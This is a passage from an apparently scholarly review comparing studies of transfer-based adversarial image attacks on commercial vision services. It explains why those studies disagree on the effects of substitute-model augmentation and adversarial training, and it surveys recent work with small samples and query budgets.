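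The two studies may also have used different baselines. Mao and colleagues compared augmented images with raw ones. The later study's standard substitutes probably already used flips and crops, at least on CIFAR-10. If so, its baseline resembles the earlier study's augmented group.

The choice of attack could also hide an effect of augmentation. Zhang, Hu and colleagues used PGD, whereas the 2022 regression averages over nine algorithms. Three of those search for the smallest change that fools the substitute, and their images rarely transferred. If augmentation lowered the success rate of one algorithm by 9 points and did not affect the other eight, the average would fall by 1 point. The regression has no term for the interaction between augmentation and attack, so it can't show whether the effect of augmentation differs between algorithms.

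The large budget in the 2022 study probably made the substitute less important as well. Mao and colleagues also tried random noise that moved every value up or down by 0.1, drawing new noise up to 1,000 times until it fooled the substitute. Without using the substitute's gradients, this noise caused misclassification rates of 39.1% on Google, 36.7% on Baidu, 25.4% on Alibaba and 16.5% on AWS. FGSM makes changes of the same size, and the regression implies that it averaged only about 30% on Google and 26% on Baidu. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because choosing noise that fools the substitute may favour images that are easy to fool. But if noise works this well, much of the misclassification at this budget comes from the size of the change, and a substitute with better gradients can improve the attack less.

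The disagreement about adversarial training has a similar explanation. In the 2022 regression, adversarial training raised the misclassification rate for objects by 1.0 point and lowered the two gender rates by 2.1 and 1.6 points. The later study found that a training budget of 1 improved transfer on all three services, while a budget of 5 lost most or all of that gain. A study that tests only one version of adversarial training could use a budget above or below the best one.

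Label mixing is probably the main cause of the conflict, but this is unproven because the training data also differed. A direct test would be to train substitutes on the same images with rotations, RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix, then use one attack to generate adversarial images from each substitute and send them to one service within a few days. Neither study tested RandAugment on a commercial service. The most similar augmentations tested were the six transformations in the 2022 study, which showed no sign of a large effect in either direction.

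### Hidden training, changing services and small samples

The companies behind these services don't disclose how they augment their training images, so tests on the services can't show whether augmentation protects a victim model. AWS may have resisted the attacks because of its augmentation, its architecture, its much larger training set or the way the researchers matched its labels. Researchers also can't measure gradient similarity or smoothness on a closed model, so they can't check whether the proposed explanations for transfer apply to these services.

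Services change without notice, and Amazon's documentation, which Mao and colleagues cite, describes Rekognition as continually learning from new data. The attacks in the two studies may therefore have targeted different models under the same name, which could explain part of the difference between their results.

A search found no tests from 2025 or 2026 that varied the augmentation used in training a substitute. Recent studies mostly change the crafting algorithm. Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025) did this in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, and their targets included commercial cloud services. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) changed how an attack combines several substitutes and tested the result on Google and Baidu. Researchers may leave augmentation unchanged partly because retraining a substitute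 can significantly increase the computation an attack needs, as Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement*.

Many of the newer tests are also too small to detect an effect of the size Cutout might have. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) used 60 images on Baidu's service and reports an advantage of at least 5%, or about three images, over competing attacks. It counts success in two ways, either when the top label is wrong or when the correct class is missing from the top five. *DP-TRAE* (2025) used the top three labels to measure success and reports a 92% success rate on 50 images, but its attack also queries the victim. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), another query-based study, compared its method with only one rival on four commercial services because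 of the price of queries.

The targets are also changing. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) tested transferred images on three commercial models that answer questions about pictures, using both yes-or-no and open-ended questions. The results published in 2022 and 2023 are still the most recent direct evidence of how a substitute's augmentation affects attacks on commercial services, but the companies have probably updated or replaced the models since then.
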